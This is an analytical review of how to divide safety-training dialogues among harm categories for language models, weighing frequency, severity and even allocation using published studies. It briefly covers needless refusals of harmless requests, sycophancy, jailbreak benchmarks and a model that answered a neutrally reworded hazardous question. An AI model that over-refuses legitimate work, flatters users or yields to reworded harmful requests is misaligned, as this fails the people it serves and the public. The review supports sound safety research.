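Some indirect evidence suggests that traffic helps developers choose what to train on. Anthropic's guidance analysis mentions training data on guidance for two newer models. One of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic (too ready to tell users what they wanted to hear) half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Other changes between the versions may have contributed, and sycophancy differs from complying with a harmful request.

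None of these studies divided training examples in proportion to traffic and compared the resulting model's refusals with those of a model trained on another split. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on their raw logs but tested only how well it followed ordinary instructions.

### The case against

Logs reflect the people who happened to use a service. Zhao and colleagues think that many of their users worked in IT or came from particular Reddit communities, and that anonymity may have attracted people with more toxic requests.

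The mix of requests also varies by model, even within one site. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with harassing or hateful user messages ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of the difference was already present in the user's first message, so it can't have been a reaction to the model's answers. A developer releasing a new model may therefore get a different mix of requests from the one in its old logs.

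Past refusals can also distort the counts. People who know that a model refuses weapons requests may stop asking, which makes the category look rarer than the demand for it, while others may rephrase the same request ten times and make it look more common. If the category shrinks in the logs and the developer cuts its training dialogues, refusals could weaken and the requests could return. There is little evidence for this cycle. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more likely to be hostile immediately after the model apologised, even when the apology wasn't part of a refusal, but models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. Neither result shows what people ask for after a refusal.

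Attackers are a more serious problem, because they look for whatever works. Zheng and colleagues' log contains about 30,000 conversations each for Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat. The moderation tool flagged user messages in 23% of the Vicuna-33B conversations, and in 95% of those it also flagged something the model wrote. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the figures were 3% and 6%. Users with harmful requests may have gone to the model that complied. However, Vicuna-13B complied almost as readily and had flagged messages in only 3% of its conversations, perhaps because it was the site's default model and attracted many ordinary visitors. These figures also compare models, and no equivalent figures show attackers moving from one harm category to another.

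Matching the frequency of real requests leaves almost no examples for the rarest harms. Under the WildChat shares, self-harm gets seven dialogues out of 1,000, and weapons get none because the tool has no label for them. But a small share can be a large number of people. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

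### Using traffic without copying its proportions

Setting a minimum number of examples for each category keeps rare categories from getting too few, but it doesn't help if the classifier has no label for a category. The developer has to start from a list of harms rather than from the classifier's labels.

Samples of conversations go out of date as users and models change. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, when the most popular models on the site were far weaker than today's, and the WildChat conversations in the published study end in May 2024. A developer could repeat the estimate on fresh samples after each release, but rare categories require very large samples. To measure a rate of 0.02% to within about 20% either way, a developer needs around 100 real cases, or about 500,000 conversations, even with a perfect classifier. A developer also can't learn from fresh samples what attackers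 will try next.

A developer can instead take the wording of requests from traffic and set the number of dialogues per category by some other rule. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used a version of this approach for its test set. The researchers started with requests spread evenly across categories, mostly from SORRY-Bench, and added 60 from real chats, with a cap on each category. They removed near-duplicates, defined as pairs of prompts that shared more than 80% of their distinct words. They also removed harmless requests to rewrite offensive text more respectfully, though someone building a training set might want to keep these as contrast examples.

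The approach runs out of requests for the harms that prevalence weighting neglects. Judging by the final counts, 44 of the 60 added prompts were in the hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation categories, even with the cap, and seven of the 14 categories got none, including weapons, privacy and non-violent crimes. Larger logs and a better classifier would find more, but for some harms a developer will still need experts to write the requests. Even OpenAI, which can draw on all of ChatGPT's traffic, used a dedicated set of 620 prompts to test how its models handle biological risks.

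## Weighting by severity

A developer can use conversation logs to measure how often people ask for help with weapons, but not how much damage that help would do. To weight by severity, the developer has to grade the harms and then turn the grades into numbers.

### How researchers grade severity

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 265,000 question-answer pairs. Annotators, helped by GPT-4, marked each pair as safe or unsafe and gave each unsafe pair one of three severity levels. They also sorted the unsafe pairs into 19 categories: national security, insults, discrimination, public health, copyright, violence, drugs, privacy, economic crime, mental manipulation, human trafficking, physical harm, sexual content, cybercrime, public order, environmental damage, psychological harm, white-collar crime and animal abuse.

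| Level | Impact | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a small, local effect, within the law | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death, usually without severe long-term consequences | Government or professional help |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses | National or international resources |

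These levels mostly measure how many people a harm affects, so one person's death can count as moderate. A developer who considers helping with a single murder one of the worst failures would need a different scale. Some examples also don't fit the definitions. Minor harm is supposed to be legal, but the minor examples include small-scale online extortion and leaving a restaurant without paying.

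OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* uses four levels that combine severity with likelihood:

- Negligible: the worst harm is low, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- Low: the worst harm is moderate, but unlikely.
- Moderate: the worst harm is moderate, with a non-trivial chance of happening.
- High: the worst harm is high, or harm that is at least moderate is likely.

These rough descriptions overlap, since an answer with a tiny chance of contributing to a pandemic fits both "negligible" and "high". A language model did the grading, and its instructions list the four levels without defining them, so it had to choose the level itself in such cases.

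Likelihood matters because sᵢ in the formula for expected harm is the average damage from one unsafe answer, and many unsafe answers cause no harm. If a severe harm counts as 100 and a minor one as 1, a severe harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 0.1, less than a minor harm that is certain to happen. A developer who used the three-level scale would have to estimate these chances separately.

### Mild and grave cases in the same category

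Both scales grade individual answers rather than categories. In Ji and colleagues' examples, a minor privacy violation is accidentally giving out a friend's contact details, and a severe one is a leak of millions of sensitive records. Their cybercrime examples range from online pranks to attacks on national infrastructure. They list no severe examples for copyright and no minor ones for human trafficking.

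A category's severity score is an average, so it depends on which requests the developer includes. Most of the prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset came from language models that the researchers had told to write three questions at a time, from minor to severe. The mix of severity levels in each category partly reflects that instruction, so it's a poor guide to the average severity of real requests.

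A safety dialogue also has no severity grade, because its answer is safe. One question in the dataset is how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. An answer that explains how counts as moderate harm, while one that suggests hiring a lawyer is safe and has no severity level. To weight safety dialogues by severity, a developer has to grade each request by the damage a fully helpful answer would do.

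Grading a large pool by hand is expensive, and automatic grading makes many errors. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. If a developer used this classifier's grades to set the weights, about a third of the severe cases would get the wrong weight.

### From grades to numbers

The scale ranks the severity levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. A developer could code three levels as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 10 and 100. With 1,000 dialogues and one category at each level, the first coding gives the categories 167, 333 and 500 dialogues, and the second gives them 9, 90 and 901.

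When categories contain a mixture of levels, the choice can even change which category comes out worst. The mixtures in this example are invented.

| Category | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Dialogues with codes 1, 2, 3 | Dialogues with codes 1, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 90% | 10% | 0% | 234 | 55 |
| Fraud | 10% | 90% | 0% | 404 | 264 |
| Cybercrime | 50% | 30% | 20% | 362 | 681 |

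Fraud gets more dialogues than cybercrime under the first coding, but fewer than half as many under the second. Both codings preserve the order of the levels, so better labelling can't show which is right.

Dividing training examples by severity requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another. For some other purposes, knowing which is worse is enough. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, trains a model to pick the less severe of two violations.

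Surveys give some support for widely spaced codes. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful Facebook post. Each participant saw half of them and said how large a fine the poster deserved and how much Facebook should spend on removing the post immediately. Participants could enter any amount, because the researchers thought a five-point scale might hide exponential differences. In every country, average severity grew exponentially from the mildest kind of post to the worst.

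However, the survey doesn't supply the codes. To compare answers across people and currencies, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the smallest amount became zero and the largest 550,000, which removes the original ratios. Countries also disagreed about which posts were worst. A post that many people see also does a different kind of damage from private instructions to one user.

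A developer can choose the ratio more directly by asking how many minor failures would be as bad as one severe failure. If the answer is 100, severe harm gets 100 times the weight of minor harm. People will still disagree about the number, but they'll know they are disagreeing about how much worse one harm is than the other.

### More examples or a larger weight in the loss

A developer can apply a severity weight by adding dialogues about the more severe harm, or by keeping the counts the same and multiplying the loss on those dialogues so that the model adjusts more to each one.

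Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, did the second of these for medical advice. They fine-tuned ten small language models on 32,000 patients' complaints with answers from health professionals. A classifier estimated the probability that each complaint was non-critical, neutral or critical, and the researchers combined these into a weight:

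w = 0.5 P(non-critical) + 1 P(neutral) + 1.5 P(critical)

The loss on a complaint x with an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, was then

−(w / T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives each token after the complaint and the earlier tokens.

The researchers also tried a milder set of coefficients (0.75, 1 and 1.25) and a stronger one (0.25, 1 and 1.75). The middle set gave the best score for all ten models. The strong set did worse than the mild one for six models, and for one of those six it also did worse than training without weights. Taken at face value, these results suggest avoiding extreme weights.

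The evidence is weak, though. The classifier was right only about 52% of the time and rarely seems to have been confident. In the paper's three examples, the weights range from about 0.96 to 1.02, so the critical complaint counted only 7% more than the non-critical one. It's hard to see why such small differences would raise one model's score from 60.1% to 67.2% when both the milder and the stronger weights left it near 60.5%. The scores also combine complaints of every severity, so they don't show whether answers to critical complaints improved.

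A limited search found no study that weighted the loss on refusals by the severity of the harm. Two papers on safety training assign weights to parts of an answer instead. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives the model's reasoning and its final response separate weights, and *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) weights individual tokens.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that doubling the weight on a dialogue is equivalent to including it twice if every update uses the whole training set. In practice, though, each update uses a small batch. If 1% of dialogues are about weapons, nearly three-quarters of batches of 32 contain none. If those dialogues have a weight of 80, the model learns nothing about weapons from most batches and then makes a sudden large adjustment. Learning is steadier with 80 copies of each weapons dialogue,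 because an average batch then contains about 14 of them.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on translation, with 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs alongside tens of millions for French or Czech. Models learned Romanian faster when the researchers sampled it more often than when they weighted its loss more heavily, although both methods reached about the same result with enough training. But when the other language was French, frequent sampling made the model overfit the Romanian examples before it had finished learning French. To solve this, the researchers oversampled Romanian heavily at first and then returned to the natural proportions.

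Neither copies nor weights add new requests. A model trained on 80 copies of ten weapons dialogues still sees only ten ways of asking.

Loss weights can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often a classifier answered "dog". The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

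When a network can fit every training example, weights no longer force a tradeoff between categories. For simple linear networks, the theory that Byrd and Lipton drew on implies that copying examples also loses its effect, because the final boundary between two classes depends on where the examples lie, not on how often each one appears. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a fuller theory of why the effect of weights fades.

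*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises earlier findings that weights seem to affect large models less than small ones. But size may not be the root cause. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the weights' fading effect to the standard cross-entropy loss, which shrinks very quickly once the network is confidently right. A loss that shrinks more slowly restored the effect and raised test accuracy by up to 9%. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the effect, but the strength of that effect then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the chosen weights.

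All of this evidence comes from classifiers. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few passes through the data, and varied answers never become fully predictable, so weights may keep more of their effect than they do in classifiers. Stock refusals are probably the exception, because Zhang and colleagues' model learned within about 100 steps to repeat a fixed refusal, after which there would be little loss left for the weights to multiply. Since an early improvement may not last, a developer who uses loss weights should check the harmful response rate for the heavily weighted category at the end of training.

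### Why a rare failure may deserve the most training

The main argument for severity weighting is that one severe failure can do more damage than many minor ones combined. If one severe failure is as bad as 1,000 minor ones, preventing it justifies as much effort as preventing all 1,000. Prevalence weighting would count it the same as a single minor failure.

Severe harms also leave a developer less chance to learn from mistakes. If a model often helps users write insults, the failures soon show up in its logs and the developer can add training. But the developer might first learn of a severe failure that happens once a year from the damage it causes. It makes sense to train against that kind of harm before release, even if nobody has asked for help with it yet.

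Severity weights also don't depend on traffic estimates, which are least reliable for rare harms. If attackers switch from fraud to weapons, the frequencies change, but a successful weapons request does as much damage as before.

These are reasons to protect more strongly against grave harms, but extra dialogues achieve little if the model already refuses such requests.

### Grave harms that models already refuse

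*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026 by an industry consortium that develops tests for AI, includes a baseline for 11 kinds of harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 24 plainly worded prompts about each harm, and automatic judges assessed the resulting 192 answers per harm. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

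| Harm | Unsafe answers | Number out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 10 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 14 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 17 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 27 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 27 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 |
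| Sexual content | 20.31% | 39 |

The models gave the fewest unsafe answers about violent crimes, weapons and child sexual exploitation. We would expect this if their developers had trained them more heavily on grave harms, but the benchmark does not record how much training each harm received.

The results also fit a simpler explanation: the rules are clearer for these harms. Almost every developer forbids help with a mass-casualty weapon, but policies on erotic fiction differ, so a model can follow its developer's policy and still fail the benchmark's. The self-harm results are evidence against a simple link between severity and how often models answer unsafely, because self-harm can end in death but the models gave unsafe answers about it as often as about intellectual property.

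The scoring rules also differ between harms. For violent crimes, an answer fails if it treats the crime as acceptable or gives practical help. For hate, defamation and some other harms, the text itself can be the harmful product, so a piece of hateful writing fails even if it contains no instructions.

Small differences in the table, such as three unsafe answers versus seven, could easily be due to chance, particularly since all eight models answered the same 24 prompts. The prompts also aren't a random sample of requests about each harm, because the researchers chose them partly by how models responded to them.

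The judges' errors are another problem. On responses that people had labelled, the judges flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those responses came from the benchmark's adversarial tests, where answers are harder to judge. The errors must be rarer on plain prompts, because a 37.9% false-alarm rate would have led the judges to flag far more than 11.08% of answers overall. But Maple and colleagues give no separate error rate for plain prompts, and a few false alarms could account for most of the weapons failures.

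A grave harm may also need few examples of its own. Kumar and colleagues found no failures on child sexual abuse after training with about 65 preference pairs, though the models may have kept some of their earlier refusals. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of weapons requests and 20% of requests for hateful text, adding 100 weapons dialogues can lower the weapons failure rate by at most one percentage point. This may still be better than adding 100 dialogues on hateful text if weapons failures are more than 20 times as bad, but only if the added dialogues remove those failures.

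### Legitimate science and hazardous examples

Refusing more questions about weapons can make a model less useful to scientists. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, meaning the same question could come from a researcher or an attacker. If the training examples teach the model only to comply or refuse, the developer must choose between blocking many legitimate questions and risking a dangerous answer.

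Training on more refusals may not even stop the dangerous answers. OpenAI's researchers asked o3, a model trained on refusals, two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. Both asked for the same technical information, but the model refused the version that sounded slightly more suspicious and fully answered the neutral one. A thousand refusals of openly malicious requests could make this problem worse by teaching the model to react to suspicious wording rather than to the information requested.

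Realistic examples would help the model recognise dangerous technical questions, but they can be hazardous to write. An expert who writes a convincing question about a missing step in making a weapon may reveal which step matters. Preference training adds a greater risk, because each pair also needs an unsafe answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their public dataset to train a harmful assistant. Under strict severity weighting, the worst material would make up most of such a dataset.

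A developer can reduce the risk by restricting access to the most sensitive examples, or by using preference pairs in which the worse answer is only vague or slightly too detailed. The second option makes the examples somewhat less realistic, and none of these studies measures how much that weakens protection.

### Making the remaining failures less severe

A developer can also reduce expected harm by lowering the severity of unsafe answers instead of their number. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* does this by training the model on three kinds of answers: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

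The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from a score for each. The reward is

r = h × s

where h measures how helpful the answer is and s how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Here s is a safety score, so a higher value means less harm. With invented scores, a very helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 0.9, s = 0.6) earns 0.54, while a safe answer that helps in part (h = 0.7, s = 1) earns 0.7. A plain refusal with h = 0.1 earns only 0.1, so the model has a reason to look for something safe to offer.

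This reward penalises serious violations more than borderline ones, but it can't make one catastrophe count as much as 1,000 thefts. Any severe or clear-cut violation gets s = 0, so detailed instructions for shoplifting can score the same as detailed instructions for a biological weapon.

To test the method, OpenAI's researchers gave two otherwise matching models the same amount of safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. A smaller share of the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated a third fewer of that model's answers as clearly unsafe.

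On biological risks, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. The difference in severity was larger between OpenAI's released models. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer about biological risks, the harm was moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may explain only part of the improvement.

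The matched pair is better evidence that changing the target answers can reduce severity without adding safety training. However, the reward changed as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the example answers. The severity grades also came from a language model. The safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably mild. A developer who tracked only the harmful response rate would have counted that as a decline in safety, even if the total damage had fallen.

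## Spreading examples evenly

Weighting harm categories by frequency or severity depends on estimates that a developer may not trust. Dividing examples evenly requires only a list of categories. It also prevents a category from getting so few dialogues that the model never learns to refuse those requests, which is often a problem in collected datasets.

### Gaps in existing datasets

Xie and colleagues measured the imbalance in ten earlier test sets of harmful requests. They used GPT-4 to sort the requests into their 44 classes. When a request fitted none of them, four of the researchers discussed whether to add a class or split an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed the list was complete.

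Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes had far more than an equal share of the requests, while self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations of personal information had far less. Some of the ten sets had no requests about legal advice or political campaigning. Xie and colleagues argue that a failure in a category with few requests can do as much damage as a failure in one with many.

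To correct this, the researchers built SORRY-Bench, which has ten requests per class. Many classes had fewer than ten left after they removed poor and duplicate requests from the earlier sets, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 requests are identical to a request in those sets.

The audit covered test sets, but developers also build training data from them. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a safety training set from 18 sources, including HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which Xie's group had audited. If training and test data both neglect self-harm, the model gets little practice at refusing such requests and the developer has too few test results to notice.

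How much a gap in coverage matters depends on how well training on one category transfers to others. *C-ΔΘ* and the other studies of transfer found a lot of it, but not enough to make every category safe. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses safety examples to preserve a model's refusals during further fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B, examples from one category usually brought attack success in that category close to zero, but didn't always fully protect other categories, which is a reason to cover them all. However, examples meant to express general safety principles kept attack success low for illegal activity, malware, fraud and privacy, so a developer may be able to fill some gaps without writing examples for each harm.

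### An even sample against a random one

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) ran the closest direct test of even allocation that a limited search found, in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had published.

The pool had no category labels, so a language model assigned one or more to each example. The 14 harm categories came from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset of questions and answers from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. Pham and colleagues then selected safety examples either at random from the whole pool or in equal numbers from each category (stratified sampling). In a third version, they sampled evenly but used only clear refusals of harmful requests.

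They tested the models on 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and another model scored each answer from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). They also measured attack success on SALAD-Bench, a large collection that includes harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques. Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and attack success was about 58%.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, even | Harm score, even, refusals only | Attack success, random | Attack success, even | Attack success, even, refusals only |
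|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 10.5% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
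| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Even sampling helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered the harm score by 11% and attack success by four percentage points. It made almost no difference at 50 or 100 examples, perhaps because spreading 50 examples over 14 categories gives each category only three or four. By 500 examples, the harm scores were the same.

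At most sizes the difference is well within the confidence intervals, but the even sample had the lower harm score at six of the seven sizes and tied at the other. If balance had no effect, the even sample would score lower in all six untied comparisons about once in 64 tries, so balance probably has a small real benefit.

Balancing a set of 150 examples lowered the harm score about as much as adding 30 randomly sampled examples would have. The score for random sampling fell from 1.48 with 150 examples to 0.95 with 250. If the decline was linear, a random sample would need about 180 examples to match the 1.32 that an even sample reached with 150. A similar calculation for 250 examples gives a benefit of about 35 examples. A developer who pays experts to write each dialogue would welcome that saving, but one who generates dialogues cheaply could get the same result by generating a few dozen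 more.

The benefit may fade for at least two reasons. Harm scores are already low with 500 examples, which leaves less room for improvement. The two kinds of sample also become more alike as they take up more of the pool. A sample of 1,000 is 40% of the pool, and a sample of all 2,483 examples would be identical under either method. The experiment therefore can't show whether balance would still help a developer choosing 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000.

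### Balance and type of answer

Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the examples in Bianchi and colleagues' pool into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. They then trained models on 50 random examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

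Limiting the sample to refusals explains much of the improvement in the refusals-only columns. Averaged over the seven sample sizes, switching from random to even sampling lowered the harm score by 0.05, and limiting the even sample to refusals lowered it by another 0.08. Attack success fell by 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points respectively. At 150 examples, though, even sampling lowered the harm score slightly more than limiting the sample to refusals did (0.16 against 0.13).

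The main comparison didn't test randomly sampled refusals, so it doesn't show how much balance helps when every example is a refusal. Pham and colleagues repeated the test on four other models, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 50 and 100 examples. Evenly sampled refusals did better than random examples every time, but the researchers had again changed both the balance and the type of answer at once. With 100 examples, Mistral's gain was also tiny, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.72.

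The paper's headline figure, a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41%, is much larger because it appears to compare the best method at 100 examples with using no safety examples. A random sample of 100 examples achieves more than half of that reduction.

Equal counts also don't guarantee a better result than random sampling. In another variant, Pham and colleagues took the most typical examples from each category, those closest to the category's average in a numerical representation of the text. This did well at 150 examples, with a harm score of 1.23, but worse than random sampling at 350 (0.81 against 0.75) and 500 (0.71 against 0.64). Typical examples may leave out unusual requests that a model also needs to be trained on. The scores for this variant have no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise. Still, a developer balancing categories should probably also vary the examples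 within each one.

### The mixture behind the comparison

A random sample has, on average, the same mix of categories as the pool it is drawn from. This pool came from paid attempts to provoke a model, not from real traffic, so the experiment doesn't compare even allocation with allocation by real-world frequency. It doesn't test allocation by severity either.

Pham and colleagues don't report how uneven the pool was. If its categories were already fairly similar in size, sampling evenly would have changed the mix little, and balancing a badly skewed pool might help more than their result suggests. They give only overall scores, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the categories that gained examples.

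The BeaverTails test favours an evenly split training set because its prompts are also split evenly among categories. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, describes the test as having 50 prompts per category, which fits its total of 700 prompts in 14 categories. Ji, Liu and colleagues also split the 140 prompts in their smaller evaluation evenly across the same categories. On a test weighted by real traffic, the random sample might do as well or better.

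The SALAD-Bench results partly address this concern. Even sampling also helped on this separate collection at 150 examples, so the benefit doesn't come only from matching BeaverTails.

### Partial balancing

Some developers trim the largest categories without making all of them equal. STAR-1 does this with an explicit rule. The dataset is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wang and colleagues built it in four steps:

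1. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o assigned each instruction to one or more of eight harm categories, and another model wrote the reasoning and answer under a safety policy for that category.
3. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.
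4. The researchers removed examples from over-represented categories and sources until 1,000 were left.

For the last step, they calculated a discard score for each example x:

D(x) = p_s(x) × p_c(x), if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise

Here p_s(x) is the share of the current dataset from the same source as x, and p_c(x) is the share in the same harm category. An example from a source with a 20% share and a category with a 30% share scores 0.06, while one from a 10% source and a 20% category scores 0.02. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score. With one label per example, eight categories average 12.5% of the dataset each, so the rule never removes examples from a category smaller than that.

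The rule can't add examples to a small category. Wang and colleagues report that their final set is much more balanced than the original 40,961 instructions. They say it is still uneven because some categories had too few examples with full marks and they preferred to keep the quality high.

Their results give that choice some support. They also trained models on 1,000 examples with an average quality score of 7.7 out of 10. A 7-billion-parameter model then gave safe answers to 84% of test requests, compared with 93% after training on the top-scoring examples. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 76% and 90%. The two training sets may have differed in balance as well as quality, but a developer who lowers the quality standard to fill a small category could easily lose more safety than the better balance adds.

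Wang and colleagues didn't test balance separately. Their other comparisons removed the written reasoning or used a different dataset. To isolate the effect of balance, someone could train the same models on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the 2,368 top-scoring examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards, so this experiment would need little compute.

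Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, balanced a much larger dataset for a classifier that screens requests and answers. Balancing reduced the 1,121,574 checked examples to 811,897, a cut of more than a quarter. They aimed for roughly 55% safe examples, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline. Among nine types of risk, they limited examples of the most common and preserved examples of the rare ones. The result was still uneven, with plenty of examples about discrimination and illegal activities but few about politically sensitive content.

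Liu and colleagues compared seven versions of their training method but kept the same balance of examples in all of them, so they didn't test its effect. Even if they had found that an even balance helped, the result might not apply to a chat model. DT-Guard has to identify the type of risk as well as detect it, so it needs examples of every type, whereas a chat model can refuse a request without identifying its category.

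A developer can also aim for broad coverage without fixing the proportions. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined 1,800 ordinary instructions with 200 safety examples from Anthropic's collection of provocative prompts. They chose the 200 to cover seven groups: violent crimes, hate and discrimination, privacy, fake news, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and illegal weapons. They don't claim to have split the examples evenly, which would have given each group about 29.

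They used the examples to train 15 pretrained models. When the training answers were plain refusals, 12 of the models complied with at most 5% of the harmful requests in each of two tests. A small set chosen for coverage can therefore greatly reduce the overall rate of compliance. But every version of the training used the same harmful requests, so the study doesn't show that coverage caused the reduction. The seven groups also have no obvious place for fraud or malware, and an overall rate could hide failures on either.

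### When a category runs out of examples

An even split needs as many examples from the scarcest category as from the largest. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, splitting 1,000 examples evenly across 14 categories would mean about 71 from each, but a category that made up 1% of the pool would have only about 25. The researchers don't explain what they did when a category ran short. They could have repeated examples, taken fewer, or counted examples with several labels more than once.

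The invented pool in this table has 1,500 distinct dialogues, from which a developer wants 500.

| Harm category | Dialogues in the pool | Random sample | Even split with repetition | As even as possible without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 900 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Fraud | 500 | 167 | 100 | 200 |
| Privacy | 60 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Weapons | 10 | 3 | 100 | 10 |

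To get 100 weapons dialogues, the developer must use each of the ten dialogues ten times. With three passes through the data, as in Pham and colleagues' experiment, the model would train on each weapons dialogue 30 times. It might learn to recognise those ten requests instead of weapons requests in general. Copies also take up 200 places in the even split, leaving only 300 distinct dialogues.

The last column reaches 500 dialogues without repeating any. The developer uses every dialogue from the three small categories and divides the remaining 400 places between harassment and fraud. Weapons gets ten dialogues instead of the three in a random sample. Ten may still be too few, and because sampling can't add new dialogues, the developer would have to write more, as Xie and colleagues did for their test.

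Repetition can be hard to see, because a pool may contain many versions of the same request. Wang and colleagues' search for duplicates removed 92% of the instructions they had collected. The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but only 16,851 different prompts. At that ratio, a category with 1,000 pairs would have only about 50 different prompts, which a developer who counted pairs could miss. It makes sense to remove near-duplicates before balancing the categories.

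None of these studies measures how much repeating examples in a small category weakens refusals. Kumar and colleagues got much worse results from a larger training set with about ten pairs per prompt, but that set was also noisier. A useful test would compare ten weapons dialogues used ten times, ten used once, and 100 different ones, with the same total amount of training. Until such a test is run, a developer could use a few copies of each example as a stopgap and report the number of distinct requests alongside the total.

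### Equal numbers for unequal harms

An even split depends on how the list divides harms, since a harm split into two categories gets more examples. The BeaverTails list has separate categories for hate speech and discrimination, although the two labels often occur together (their correlation is 0.41). Drugs and weapons share one category. If a developer gave each of the 14 categories 100 dialogues, hate speech and discrimination would get 200 in total, while drugs and weapons would get 100.

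A more detailed list of harm categories solves part of this problem. Xie and colleagues argue that narrow classes let developers leave out topics they consider acceptable, such as legal advice, without losing the rest of a broad category. But narrow classes run out of examples sooner, and someone still has to decide which distinctions deserve their own class.

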